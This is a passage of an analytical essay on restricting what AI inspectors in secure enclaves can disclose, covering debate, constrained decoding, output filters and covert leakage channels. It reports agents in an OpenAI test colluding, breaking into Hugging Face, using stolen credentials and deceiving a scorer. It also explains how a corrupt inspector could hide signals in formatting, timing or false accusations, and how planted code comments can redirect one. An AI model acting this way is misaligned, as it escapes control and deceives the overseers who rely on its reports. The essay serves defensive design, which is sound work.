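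*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on disputed factual claims instead of stories, and debate beat one-sided advice for all five kinds of judge, human and artificial. The most informative follow-up here is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known technologies, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable model than those in the early experiments.

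Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. One-sided advice did not help. Accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Even after debate, the judges did little better than a coin toss, and far worse than the 84 and 88 per cent of the early experiments. The tasks differ in too many ways to compare the scores directly, but one difference is that these debaters had no hidden text from which to give the judge certified quotations.

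Debate had mixed results when the judges were language models. It raised GPT-5.2's score from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 85.3 to 78.9, possibly by chance. These results matter for any plan to hold the debate inside the enclave and release only the result, because the judge would have to be a model. Earlier studies reviewed by Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps when the debaters know more than the judge. Inspectors with access to the code would meet that condition if the judge had no access to it.

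Debate also gives an inspector more opportunities to leak information. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a correct verdict can usually be supported by different arguments. A debater can convey something else, without losing the debate, by choosing which true claims to make and how to order and frame them. In their mathematical model, a debater reports a series of probabilities and shifts each one slightly to signal a hidden fact. Small shifts don't affect who wins. The information leaked per round grows with the square of the shift, so a debater who halves the shift needs four times as many rounds to leak the same amount. The total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds until the fact is fully revealed. Checking for persistent bias across rounds reduces this leak, but Holland and colleagues do not claim that it keeps the transcript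 confidential.

### Critics find real faults and invent others

A critique is a more modest kind of explanation that lists faults in a piece of work, and the reader can look at each one. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human programmers in 63 per cent of cases, and the model also caught more bugs. But it also invented bugs, which could mislead a reader into changing sound code. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

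Unlike those people, an official at the agency can't read the code, so an invented fault looks the same as a real one unless someone inside the enclave removes it first.

### Stated reasons and real causes

A report can be accurate in every detail and still leave out why the inspector reached its verdict. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and selected the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In the remaining cases, the written reasoning gave some other route to the answer.

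An inspector could fail in the same way. Suppose a comment in the developer's code says that an outside auditor has already approved the module. The inspector believes it and therefore answers "compliant", then writes an orderly account of the twelve graders that doesn't mention the comment. A reader would look for errors in that account and not learn that the inspector had relied on the comment.

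How much this matters depends on whether anyone can check the account. If a second inspector confirms from the records that none of the twelve graders received the chain of thought, the verdict is right however the first inspector reached it. If nobody can check the account, readers have only the inspector's own description of its reasoning, which is weak evidence of how it actually reasoned.

These models are old, and hints in exam questions are an artificial case. Newer systems can be surprisingly frank in their reasoning. In the Hugging Face incident, described below, agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside their assigned task, and then did it anyway. But they wrote this in private reasoning, not in a report for an inspecting party.

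### Persuasive text

An explanation may also convince people when it is wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when these experts chose their issues, did research in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The advantage seems to come from the speed and quantity of information. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

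Persuasiveness can do harm when it helps false claims as much as true ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people were unsure of the truth. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only with people who were already confident of the truth, and an official who has never seen the developer's code is unlikely to have that confidence.

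Neither study tested inspection reports. The first concerns live conversation, whereas a model writing a fixed 800-token report has less room to present facts and cannot answer objections. An honest inspector also has no stake in the verdict, although training may have taught it to write in ways that people approve of. Still, the findings are a reason to be wary of judging an explanation by how well it convinces readers. In the example with 67 flagged cases, readers who were convinced every time would uphold all 49 false alarms.

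### The Hugging Face investigation

The best recent argument for free text comes from an investigation of a break-in by AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents attack a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, the "flag". Agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI first said they did this to steal solutions.

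Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and a record of the agents' shared message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

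The report gives a different account of the motive. Many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents had already worked out how to calculate the flags. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating, so they wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The scorer was the main motive for around 60, and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the transcript check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

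A preset list of motives might have included "stealing answers", but it is hard to imagine anyone adding "deceiving a check that does not exist" or anticipating how the agents organised themselves. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. It also had others recruit agents near the end of their runs for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks, so that the rest could learn from the results.

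A list would have captured some of the findings. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions beforehand, and several could have been answered yes or no. "Yes" would have been a correct and useful answer to whether the agents had collaborated significantly. It would also have been correct when asked whether they had taken active steps to conceal their actions, but rather misleading, since most readers would take it to mean that the agents were hiding from people. METR found that the agents worked hard to deceive the scorer and get past automated security checks, but found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive humans.

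The investigation was cooperative, and OpenAI kept considerable control over the text. It could remove any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' private reasoning, while METR's confidential version had over a hundred. METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without disclosing it, and it stated that OpenAI had not. A rival state is unlikely to be offered such terms or to accept them.

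The investigation also shows how much an AI system's explanation needs checking. The transcripts were so long that METR left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten passages, of which between three and six were real. METR did not have time to check the count of motives in detail, so the figures of 97 and 89 may also contain errors.

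In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it routine diagnostics. The AI analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR had a second analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the change. The METR researchers could recognise that both analysts had much the same bias because they knew what the agent had done. An agency that received only the analysts' reports would have had two accounts that roughly agreed, and no way to tell that both were misleading.

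## How is an inspector held to a fixed set of answers?

A language model can still write something other than the four agreed answers. The parties can tell it in the prompt to reply with one word, but a comment planted in the developer's code might override that instruction, and a tampered model could ignore it. Two technical measures are more reliable. Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the agreed format as the model writes, which mainly helps it produce a usable verdict. An output filter, which is simple code separate from the model, limits what can leak by releasing an answer only if it is on the agreed list.

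### Blocking tokens one at a time

A language model writes one token at a time. With constrained decoding, each token takes five steps:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability.
2. A separate program, which keeps track of the output so far, marks the tokens that could still lead to a permitted answer.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
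5. It chooses a token, either at random in proportion to these probabilities or by taking the most likely one.

The program in step 2 may be a parser or a finite-state machine. The parser in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) takes the unfinished text and a formal grammar and returns the allowed next tokens. A finite-state machine is a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) describes how the software library Outlines builds one from an output schema, the agreed list of fields and the values each may take. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer constrained decoding to their customers.

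Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the calculation roughly as follows, where $x$ is everything the model has read and reasoned so far, $s_{<t}$ is the answer up to this point, and $V_C$ is the set of permitted next tokens:

$$P_C(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C(s_{<t})]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{s' \in V_C(s_{<t})} P(s' \mid x, s_{<t})$$

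The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other. $Z_t$ is the total probability the model originally assigned to permitted tokens.

Suppose the list has only two answers, each a single token, and the model gives "violation" a probability of 0.20 and "compliant" 0.10. The other 0.70 is on tokens that would begin some other reply, such as "The logs for May are incomplete". Then $Z_t$ is 0.30, so the probability of "violation" rises to $0.20/0.30 = 0.67$ and that of "compliant" to 0.33. If the software always takes the most likely token, it will answer "violation" every time. The decision will look firm to the agency, even though the model would usually have written something else without the restriction.

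The enclave's software has access to $Z_t$, so it could check for this. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, measured how much probability such a mask removes when small models choose one of ten software tools or answer "None". The removed share had little relation to the accuracy lost on each question until it reached about 48 per cent, after which the loss grew steeply. An inspector could therefore return "error" whenever the mask removes more than an agreed share. Lee didn't test this safeguard, and the right threshold for a large model might be quite different. But the safeguard wouldn't increase leakage capacity, because "error" is already on the list.

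### Distortion over several tokens

Masking causes a subtler problem when an answer takes several tokens, because the mask checks whether a token could still lead to a permitted answer, but not how likely the model is to produce one after that token.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *The Parser Already Knows* with strings of five binary digits. A string that starts with 0 must be 00000, while a string that starts with 1 may continue in any way, which makes 17 permitted strings. A model with no preferences should produce each with probability 1/17. Under masking, it chooses 0 or 1 as the first digit with equal probability, and if it chooses 0, it has to write four more zeros. It therefore produces 00000 half the time.

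The same thing could happen to an inspector. Suppose it starts its answer with "compliant" 60 per cent of the time, but in 95 per cent of those cases adds "except between 4 and 13 May". It writes "violation" and stops 30 per cent of the time, and it starts with a forbidden word in the remaining 10 per cent. The mask forces it to stop after "compliant", so it gives that answer with probability $0.60/0.90 = 67$ per cent. Without the mask, "compliant" would have been its complete answer only 3 per cent of the time, against 30 per cent for "violation". Among permitted answers, that is 9 per cent against 91, so by cutting off the exception the mask has made "compliant" the more likely verdict instead of "violation".

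Grammar-aligned decoding aims for the 9 and 91. As *AdapTrack* (2025) states the goal, any two permitted outputs should keep the relative probabilities that the unconstrained model gave them:

$$\frac{P(s \mid C)}{P(s' \mid C)} = \frac{P(s)}{P(s')}$$

To achieve this, the software has to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, without constraints, would then complete a permitted output. For long outputs it can't calculate that chance exactly, because there are too many continuations. A 2024 method called ASAp estimates it from earlier samples that went wrong, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that the estimates can take thousands of samples to start converging. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) gets exact results by discarding whole samples that break the rules and avoiding the same dead ends afterwards. Özgü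 and colleagues train a small model to predict the correction from the parser's state. On average, their best versions came four to five times closer to the target than masking did (measured by a standard distance between distributions) and took at most 1.25 times as long. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the language model itself while the mask is on.

An inspector with four possible answers needs none of these methods. The software can have the model score each complete answer and then rescale the four scores, which gives exactly 9 and 91 per cent.

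However, no such correction helps in the first example, because each answer was a single token and masking was already exact. The probabilities 0.67 and 0.33 are correct for the choice between the two permitted answers, but they don't show that the model gave a higher probability to a reply that wasn't on the list.

### What format rules do to accuracy

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) began the debate about whether format rules make models less accurate. It tested models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo with and without the requirement to answer in a format such as JSON, which stores data in labelled fields, and found that stricter formats generally led to worse reasoning. One cause was the order of the fields. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before doing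 any working. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a list, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better. An inspector's verdict is formally a classification, but reaching it takes a lot of reasoning.

The software company dottxt replied that the comparison was unfair because the constrained and unconstrained models had received different prompts. Later experiments mostly support this objection. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. In six open-weight models, the request alone lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcement lowered them by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models they tested scored no lower on average when asked for a format. But enforcement can still greatly reduce performance in particular cases. GPT-5.4 nano, one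 of those three models, scored 59 points lower on mathematics when the software enforced XML, another data format.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same, masking can't reduce the probability of the correct answer. If the correct answer $Y^*$ is on the list, masking changes its probability from $P(Y^*)$ to $P(Y^*)/Z^*$, where $Z^*$ is the product of the $Z_t$ over the steps that produce it. Since $Z^*$ is never more than 1, the probability stays the same or rises. In their experiments with open models, rules that excluded impossible answers (for example, by requiring exactly four letters) raised accuracy by up to 17.4 per cent.

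This result is less reassuring for an inspector, because dividing by $Z^*$ also raises the probability of wrong answers on the list. In the two-answer example, "compliant" goes from 0.10 to 0.33, so the risk of wrongly clearing a developer that broke the rule more than triples. Nguyen and colleagues count an unusable reply as an error, just like a wrong answer. But an unusable reply only requires an agency to repeat the inspection, while a wrong verdict may lead it to punish an innocent developer or miss a violation.

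The proof also assumes that the correct answer is on the list. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested what models do when it isn't, by showing them a social media post with 12,400 likes but no visible replies and asking how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 declined to describe the reaction 98 per cent of the time when it could answer in prose, but invented one in all 40 trials when it had to fill in a required "sentiment" field. It stopped inventing reactions when "insufficient evidence" was an option, but the nine open-weight models still invented them in at least 60 per cent of trials. These are one researcher's results from small samples.

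Lee found a milder version of the same problem in the experiment with software tools, even though "None" was always on the list. Where "None" was correct, restricting the output lowered accuracy in four of six tests, by up to 29.5 points, and raised it in none. Where one of the tools was correct, the restriction helped every time. The three models had at most 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. But the pattern is a concern for an inspector, because it suggests that a forced choice can push a model towards a definite finding when it should decline to make one.

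The clearest evidence that a validly formatted output can be wrong also comes from small models. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on turning meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was validly formatted with or without constrained decoding, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5 to 48 per cent when the software enforced the format. In one case, the model booked 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. This matters for inspection because Rowstron's more private design runs a small open-weight model inside the enclave. The alternative sends some of the developer's data to an outside company's larger model.

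With larger models, enforcement usually makes little difference. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested it on three commercial models extracting facts from audio material, and the share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

### Reason first, answer last

The usual remedy is to let the model reason in ordinary prose and apply the constraint only to its final answer. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, compared this with free answers and with reasoning inside a detailed JSON form, on hard mathematics problems:

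| Model | Free text only | Reasoning inside the form | Free reasoning, then the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |

Fan argues that a strong model has capacity to spare for the form, while a weaker one has to divide its effort. Haiku lost most of its accuracy simply because the form used up its token allowance, but GPT-4o-mini did badly even with plenty of tokens. A strong model may also lose accuracy when the problems are hard enough. On competition mathematics, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2 per cent with free reasoning and 91.0 per cent inside the form.

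Requiring an answer without any reasoning is even worse. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer directly to a piece of software, the model wrote no working and its score fell from 60 to 10 per cent. There is also a theoretical reason for such failures. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Banerjee and colleagues that limiting a model to a finite set of outputs, with no room for reasoning, reduces the range of problems it can solve.

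An AI inspector can write hundreds of pages of reasoning about the developer's code before it answers, because those pages stay in the enclave and don't count towards the leakage capacity. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method in which the model writes freely until it produces a particular token, which switches the mask on. The method added fewer than 15 tokens to each answer.

Free reasoning should also reduce the distortion. Once the inspector has traced what text each of the twelve graders receives, it should put most of its probability on one of the permitted answers, so the mask will have little to remove. If 0.70 of the probability is still on other words at that point, that suggests a problem, such as incomplete logs or a question that doesn't fit what the inspector found.

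### A valid format can still carry a report

An output can follow its schema perfectly and still leak a great deal. Suppose that the inspector sends this:

```
{"verdict": "violation", "confidence": 0.83, "note": "..."}
```

If the "note" field accepts any text, the form is a free-text report with a verdict attached, and 800 tokens in that field can carry the same 2,000 bits as anywhere else. But in Usman's experiments, open text fields were where GPT-5.5 stayed honest. When asked to quote a customer whose call nobody had transcribed, it wrote that no quote was available. Any field that accepts such caveats can also carry the developer's secrets.

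Deleting the note is not enough, because there are many ways to write the same information in JSON. Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, lists several places where AI agents could hide signals in messages that follow all the rules, including the order of fields, the precision of numbers, the choice between synonyms and the timing. The capacities in this table come from counting the possibilities in made-up cases:

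| What the inspector can vary | Example | Capacity in bits | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field order | Five fields in any order | 6.9 | One fixed order |
| Spacing | Ten places where a space is optional | 10 | No optional spaces |
| Capital letters | Either case for each letter of "violation" | 9 | Lower case only |
| Number precision | Confidence from 0 to 1 with six decimals | 19.9 | Fewer permitted values |
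| Length | 0 to 255 extra bytes at the end | 8 | Fixed length |
| Response time | Any second within 20 minutes | 10.2 | Fixed release time |

Spacing and field order could each carry at least three times as much information as a choice among four verdicts. The developer might well overlook them, because most software that reads JSON ignores both.

The remedies in the first three rows all amount to requiring a canonical form, in which each permitted answer has exactly one spelling, down to the last byte. This isn't enough for numbers, because a confidence level fixed at two decimals has one spelling per value but can still take 101 values and carry 6.7 bits. A canonical form also doesn't prevent covert encoding in borderline cases, where two verdicts are both defensible.

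A fixed length means that every answer, including any attachments, must take up the same number of bytes, with any padding chosen in advance and not by the model. In Rowstron's design, the inspecting party also receives an encrypted log of the whole inspection. It can't open the log without the inspected party's help, but it can see the log's length, which a corrupt inspector could adjust by doing more or less work. The verdict's digital signature also needs care, because some signature schemes include a random number, and a corrupt signer could choose one that carries a message.

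A fixed release time prevents the inspector from signalling by answering quickly or slowly. Rowstron suggests making every response take the same time, for example 20 minutes, but did not build this. For a quarterly inspection, the parties could agree on a date and hour. The clock has to be outside the model's control, and if the model hasn't finished in time, the software should send "error".

The software should always send something, because the option of staying silent would give the inspector five possible outputs instead of four and raise the limit from 2 bits to 2.3. Usman had to exclude one model from part of his tests because it returned nothing in 35 of 40 trials when the software enforced the format.

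### The output filter

The filter can apply all of these rules in a few lines:

```
answer = read_model_output(deadline)   # empty if the model is late
codes  = {"compliant": 0, "violation": 1,
          "cannot determine": 2, "error": 3}
code   = codes.get(answer, 3)          # anything else becomes "error"
wait_until(release_time)
send(code)
```

This program looks up the model's text in the list and sends its own number instead of the text, so any unusual spacing, capitals or extra sentences are lost. Rowstron's prototype has a simpler filter, which checks that each response is one of the four permitted words in lower case.

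The filter enforces the $\log_2 k$ limit even if a rival has retrained the model or the model is following instructions from a comment in the code. The developer can rely on this limit without understanding the model, but it has to read the filter's short program, use attestation to confirm that this program is running, and check that data can't leave the enclave any other way.

Constrained decoding also works whatever the model's weights are, because it masks tokens after the model has scored them. But it is part of the large and complicated software that runs the model, and it controls only the text that passes through it, so an inspector that can use tools might still write a file or open a network connection. Commercial versions aren't always reliable. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, turning on enforcement lowered the share of GPT-5.4's outputs that passed the JSON check from 86.9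 to 80.8 per cent, although it raised the share for two Google models.

Using a filter without a mask also makes the model's doubt visible. In the two-answer example, masking turned probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10 into 0.67 and 0.33. Without the mask, the filter would send "violation" 20 per cent of the time, "compliant" 10 per cent and "error" 70 per cent. The agency would then know that it didn't have a reliable finding. This advantage disappears if the software keeps asking the model until it gives a permitted answer, because the results are then 67 and 33 per cent again. The parties should therefore limit retries, perhaps to just one.

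This suggests using a filter in every design and constrained decoding only where the model needs it. A capable model that has reasoned its way to a verdict can write one word correctly without constrained decoding, and if it writes something else, the agency should see an error. Small models may need it. In Ray's main experiment, only 61.5 per cent of outputs had the right format when the prompt alone asked for it, and an inspector that returned "error" in more than a third of cases would be of little use.

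### Restricted answers inside an AI agent

The same technique can keep out planted instructions. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa and colleagues at Microsoft consider AI agents that read material from strangers, such as emails, which may contain such instructions. One protection is to have a separate model read the untrusted text and return only a restricted type of data, such as yes or no or an item from a list, so the agent that makes the decisions never sees the text. A planted instruction may still cause a wrong "yes", but it can't give the agent a new command, because a single bit is too small to contain one.

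An AI inspector could use this arrangement within the enclave. A separate model could read each grader's code and answer only whether that grader receives the chain of thought, and ordinary code could combine the twelve answers. A comment claiming that an outside auditor has already approved the module could then mislead the model reading that file, but not the models checking the other eleven. A fixed verdict protects the agency in a similar way. If the agency uses its own AI system to process the inspector's output, a free-text report could pass on an instruction that the developer planted in its code, but a number from 0 to 3 could not.

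## What should the list of permitted answers contain?

The two parties must decide what goes on the list, because the output filter only enforces the list they give it. The agency would learn much more if answers included a few fields beyond the bare verdict, and these fields would have only a small fraction of the drawbacks of a written report.

### Pricing each field

Suppose the two states divide their rule into sixteen numbered clauses. Clause 1 covers graders that developers designed to read the chain of thought, clause 2 covers graders that read a summary of it, clause 3 covers a removal step that is missing or broken, and so on. The output schema could then have four fields:

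```
verdict      compliant, violation, cannot determine, error
clause       1 to 16
severity     1 to 4  (by how many days the breach lasted)
confidence   1 to 4
```

If every output has a value in every field, there are $4 \times 16 \times 4 \times 4 = 1{,}024$ possible outputs, so each output can carry 10 bits. Most of them make no sense, since a compliant developer hasn't broken any clause. But a corrupt inspector could answer "compliant" every quarter and put 8 bits of the developer's secrets in the other three fields.

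The filter should therefore accept those three fields only with "violation". This leaves $3 + 16 \times 4 \times 4 = 259$ outputs, or 8.02 bits, which is about 2 bits fewer than before. The amount an inspector can send without accusing anyone falls much further, from 9.6 bits (768 outputs) to 1.6 bits (three outputs). To send the weights of all twelve graders, a corrupt inspector would have to report a violation ten quarters in a row, and the developer would surely protest.

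An honest inspector uses little of this capacity. For the agency that is 94 per cent sure of compliance, the three extra fields raise the average from 0.42 bits to at most 0.58.

In the invented case the output would be "violation, 3, 2, 4". From clause 3, the agency learns that the removal step failed, so the developer probably didn't set out to train on the chain of thought. The developer's engineers also learn where to look. Severity 2 might mean between one day and two weeks. The exact dates in the free-text report would take about 12 bits to convey, because a quarter of 91 days contains 4,186 possible pairs of first and last days.

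The confidence field helps the agency decide which findings to check first. Take the 67 flagged cases from the earlier example, of which 18 were real violations. If the top confidence band held 12 of the real ones and 4 of the 49 false alarms, a finding in that band would be right 75 per cent of the time, and a finding in the lower bands only 12 per cent of the time. (This split is made up.)

Confidence is also the easiest of the three fields to misuse. The developer can check the clause and the number of days against its own logs, but nobody can prove that an inspector should have chosen band 3 instead of band 4. The parties could omit the confidence field or allow only two bands.

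### Counts and pointers

The inspector could report how many transcripts reached a grader with the chain of thought still in them. An exact count of up to a million would take about 20 bits to report, whereas one of five broad bands would take 2.3.

Small counts need special care, because a count of one describes a single record. *Auditor in a box*, a post about a prototype that runs an open model in an enclave under a plan both sides have signed, gives the example of an output filter with a "k-anonymity floor". Ordinary code then withholds any figure that covers fewer than an agreed number of people or records. If the floor were 1,000, the lowest band would be "under 1,000". The agency could still work out a small count by asking about two overlapping periods and subtracting one answer from the other, so the agreement has to fix the periods too.

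A floor like this protects individuals, such as users whose conversations are in the logs. It does less to protect trade secrets, because large counts can also be revealing. A rival could infer a good deal about the size of the training run from a figure of forty million affected transcripts. Giving the share of the quarter's transcripts affected, such as "between 1 and 10 per cent", would be safer.

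The schema could also let the inspector identify the offending record by its hash, as in Cankaya's design, where the agency already holds the hash of every record. The agency can't read the record, but it can demand a second inspection of it, and the developer can't substitute another record because the hash wouldn't match.

A hash is usually 256 bits long, but pointing to a record doesn't have to take that many. If both sides hold the same list of 1,000 files, about 10 bits are enough to identify one of them. The filter has to check that the hash is on that list. If it checked only that the output looked like a hash, a corrupt inspector could send any 256 bits it chose.

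| Fields in the schema | Possible outputs | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 4 | 2.0 |
| Add clause, with "violation" only | 19 | 4.2 |
| Add severity | 67 | 6.1 |
| Add confidence | 259 | 8.0 |
| Add a count in five bands | 1,283 | 10.3 |
| Add a pointer to one of 1,000 files | 1,280,003 | 20.3 |

The full schema can carry about a hundredth as much information as an 800-token report. The pointer accounts for half of that capacity, but it may still be the most worthwhile field on the list because it is the only one that lets somebody check the finding against the evidence. However, it also means a corrupt inspector would need only four quarters, rather than ten, to send the graders' weights.

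*Auditor in a box* suggests that the inspector could output a single bit a week, answering a question such as whether a lab is training on its models' chain of thought. How often the inspector answers can matter more than how long each answer is, since one bit a week adds up to 52 bits a year, while four quarterly outputs from the 259-output schema add up to 32.

### Why the list needs "cannot determine" and "error"

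"Cannot determine" and "error" both mean that the agency has no finding, but for different reasons. "Cannot determine" is a judgement about the evidence, for instance that the logs for May are incomplete. "Error" means that the inspection system failed, perhaps because the model ran out of time. The agency can rerun the inspection after an error, but a rerun won't recover missing logs.

Without these answers, the inspector would have to guess. The earlier example had a thousand inspections, with 20 violations and 980 compliant cases. Suppose that in 82 of these inspections, including two of the violations, the logs are too poor to support a finding. If the inspector must answer "compliant" or "violation", it does no better than a coin toss in these 82 cases, so it flags one of the two violations and 40 of the 80 compliant developers. In the other 918 cases, it catches 17 of 18 violations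 and wrongly flags 9 developers.

| | Real violations flagged | False alarms | "Violation" verdicts that are right | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 18 | 49 | 27% | 0 |
| Allowed to abstain | 17 | 9 | 65% | 82 |

The inspector is equally good in both rows. Abstention removes 40 false accusations and loses one lucky catch, but leaves the agency with 82 cases to re-examine. The size of the benefit depends on these invented figures and on the inspector recognising when it is guessing. Usman's and Lee's experiments suggest that models often don't recognise this, even when the list includes a suitable answer.

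The agency would also like to know why the inspector couldn't decide. Allowing four standard reasons, such as missing records or an ambiguous clause, would raise the number of outputs from 259 to 262, adding less than 0.02 bits to the total. However, the number of outputs that accuse nobody would double from three to six, so a corrupt inspector could send 2.6 bits instead of 1.6 without accusing anyone. Whether the list should include these reasons depends on how far the developer trusts the inspector.

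### How each side can abuse them

A developer that is breaking the rule would much prefer "cannot determine" to "violation", and it controls the records. Cankaya works from a principle that Aumann and Lindell set out for adversaries who want to stay hidden: they won't cheat if the chance of detection times the cost of getting caught exceeds the expected gain. With a third possible outcome, this becomes

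$$p_v C_v + p_u C_u > G$$

Here $p_v$ and $p_u$ are the chances that a cheat receives "violation" and "cannot determine", $C_v$ and $C_u$ are its losses from those answers, and $G$ is its gain from cheating. Suppose that $C_v = 4G$ and that "cannot determine" has no consequences, so $C_u = 0$. With clean logs, a cheat receives "violation" 90 per cent of the time, so its expected loss is $3.6G$, which exceeds its gain. If it can muddle its logs until the chances are 20 per cent for "violation" and 70 per cent for "cannot determine", its expected loss falls to $0.8G$ and cheating becomes worthwhile.

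In this example, a fairly small penalty for a "cannot determine" answer would restore deterrence. It needs to be just over $0.29G$, about a fourteenth of the penalty for getting caught. A second, more intrusive inspection at the developer's expense might be enough. But honest developers with poor logs would face the same penalty, so it must be bearable and must not mark them as cheats.

Cankaya describes the same tension. Deterrence weakens if a cheating party can pass off an anomaly as a malfunction, but false accusations will soon destroy the agreement if the agency treats every bug as a deliberate breach. He wants the parties to test the system to learn what false alarms it typically produces, then agree on steps of increasing disclosure that end by attributing each anomaly to either a fault or malice. He doesn't specify the steps.

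Clear definitions can settle some of the ambiguity in advance. Cankaya distinguishes three ways an inspection can stop early. If the developer can't produce a record that matches its hash, it has failed outright. If repeating the computation gives a result different from the recorded one, the cause may be a technical problem or a false description, and the parties have to investigate. If the two sides' trusted computers give different results from each other, that also prompts an investigation. In the example schema, failing to produce a record that the developer committed to should count as a violation of a separate clause, because otherwise a developer could easily get a verdict of "cannot determine" by losing the evidence.

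The inspecting party can abuse faults too. Cankaya notes that a device working for the agency could give a wrong result so that the computers disagree. Each such fault can leak one bit, since the agency sees whether a disclosure arrived. He proposes an agreed limit on how often faults may happen before they raise suspicion.

Limiting the number of faults helps, but the timing of the permitted faults still carries information. With no limit, forty quarterly inspections could leak 40 bits. Allowing at most two faults in those ten years leaves 821 possible patterns, or 9.7 bits. A system that runs a thousand audits and tolerates ten faults could still leak 78 bits, almost enough for the weights of the twelve graders. The limit for a system that screens workloads every day therefore has to be an absolute number, because even a small percentage would permit many faults.

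A model can also send a signal by making a false accusation. A reader commenting on *Auditor in a box* imagines a model that checks whether a lab uses a certain training technique and, if so, accuses the lab of something else. The accusation would fail on appeal, but only after the signal had been received. The reader suggests using five models from auditing companies in five countries and releasing only the majority's answer, so that three models would have to collude to send a signal this way.

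The post relies on appeals to correct false alarms. It argues that a mistaken flag implies that exonerating evidence exists somewhere, and it gives the accused party a fixed time to submit more context or propose a better question, which the model then examines inside the enclave. A public ledger records every attempt, because a dishonest party could keep rewording its appeal until one version happened to pass. Appeals seem sensible when the model has misread a function, but they work less well when the records that would clear the developer no longer exist. Those cases should have received "cannot determine" in the first place. The ledger also includes the model's summary, a few words long, of each successful appeal. A code from a fixed list would be safer than even this small amount of free text.

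### Composing a report from one-word answers

Rowstron's design gives the inspecting party an explanation without letting the inspector write one. A second AI system, which he calls the verifier, runs on the inspecting party's own computers. It puts closed questions to the inspector and writes its own account of the answers. An inspection proceeds as follows:

1. The inspected party takes a hash of every file, so that it can't change one unnoticed during the inspection.
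2. It sets a maximum number of questions, for example 40, and of file requests for each question, for example 50.
3. The verifier takes a broad question, such as whether some code does what a research paper describes, and turns part of it into a question with a one-word answer.
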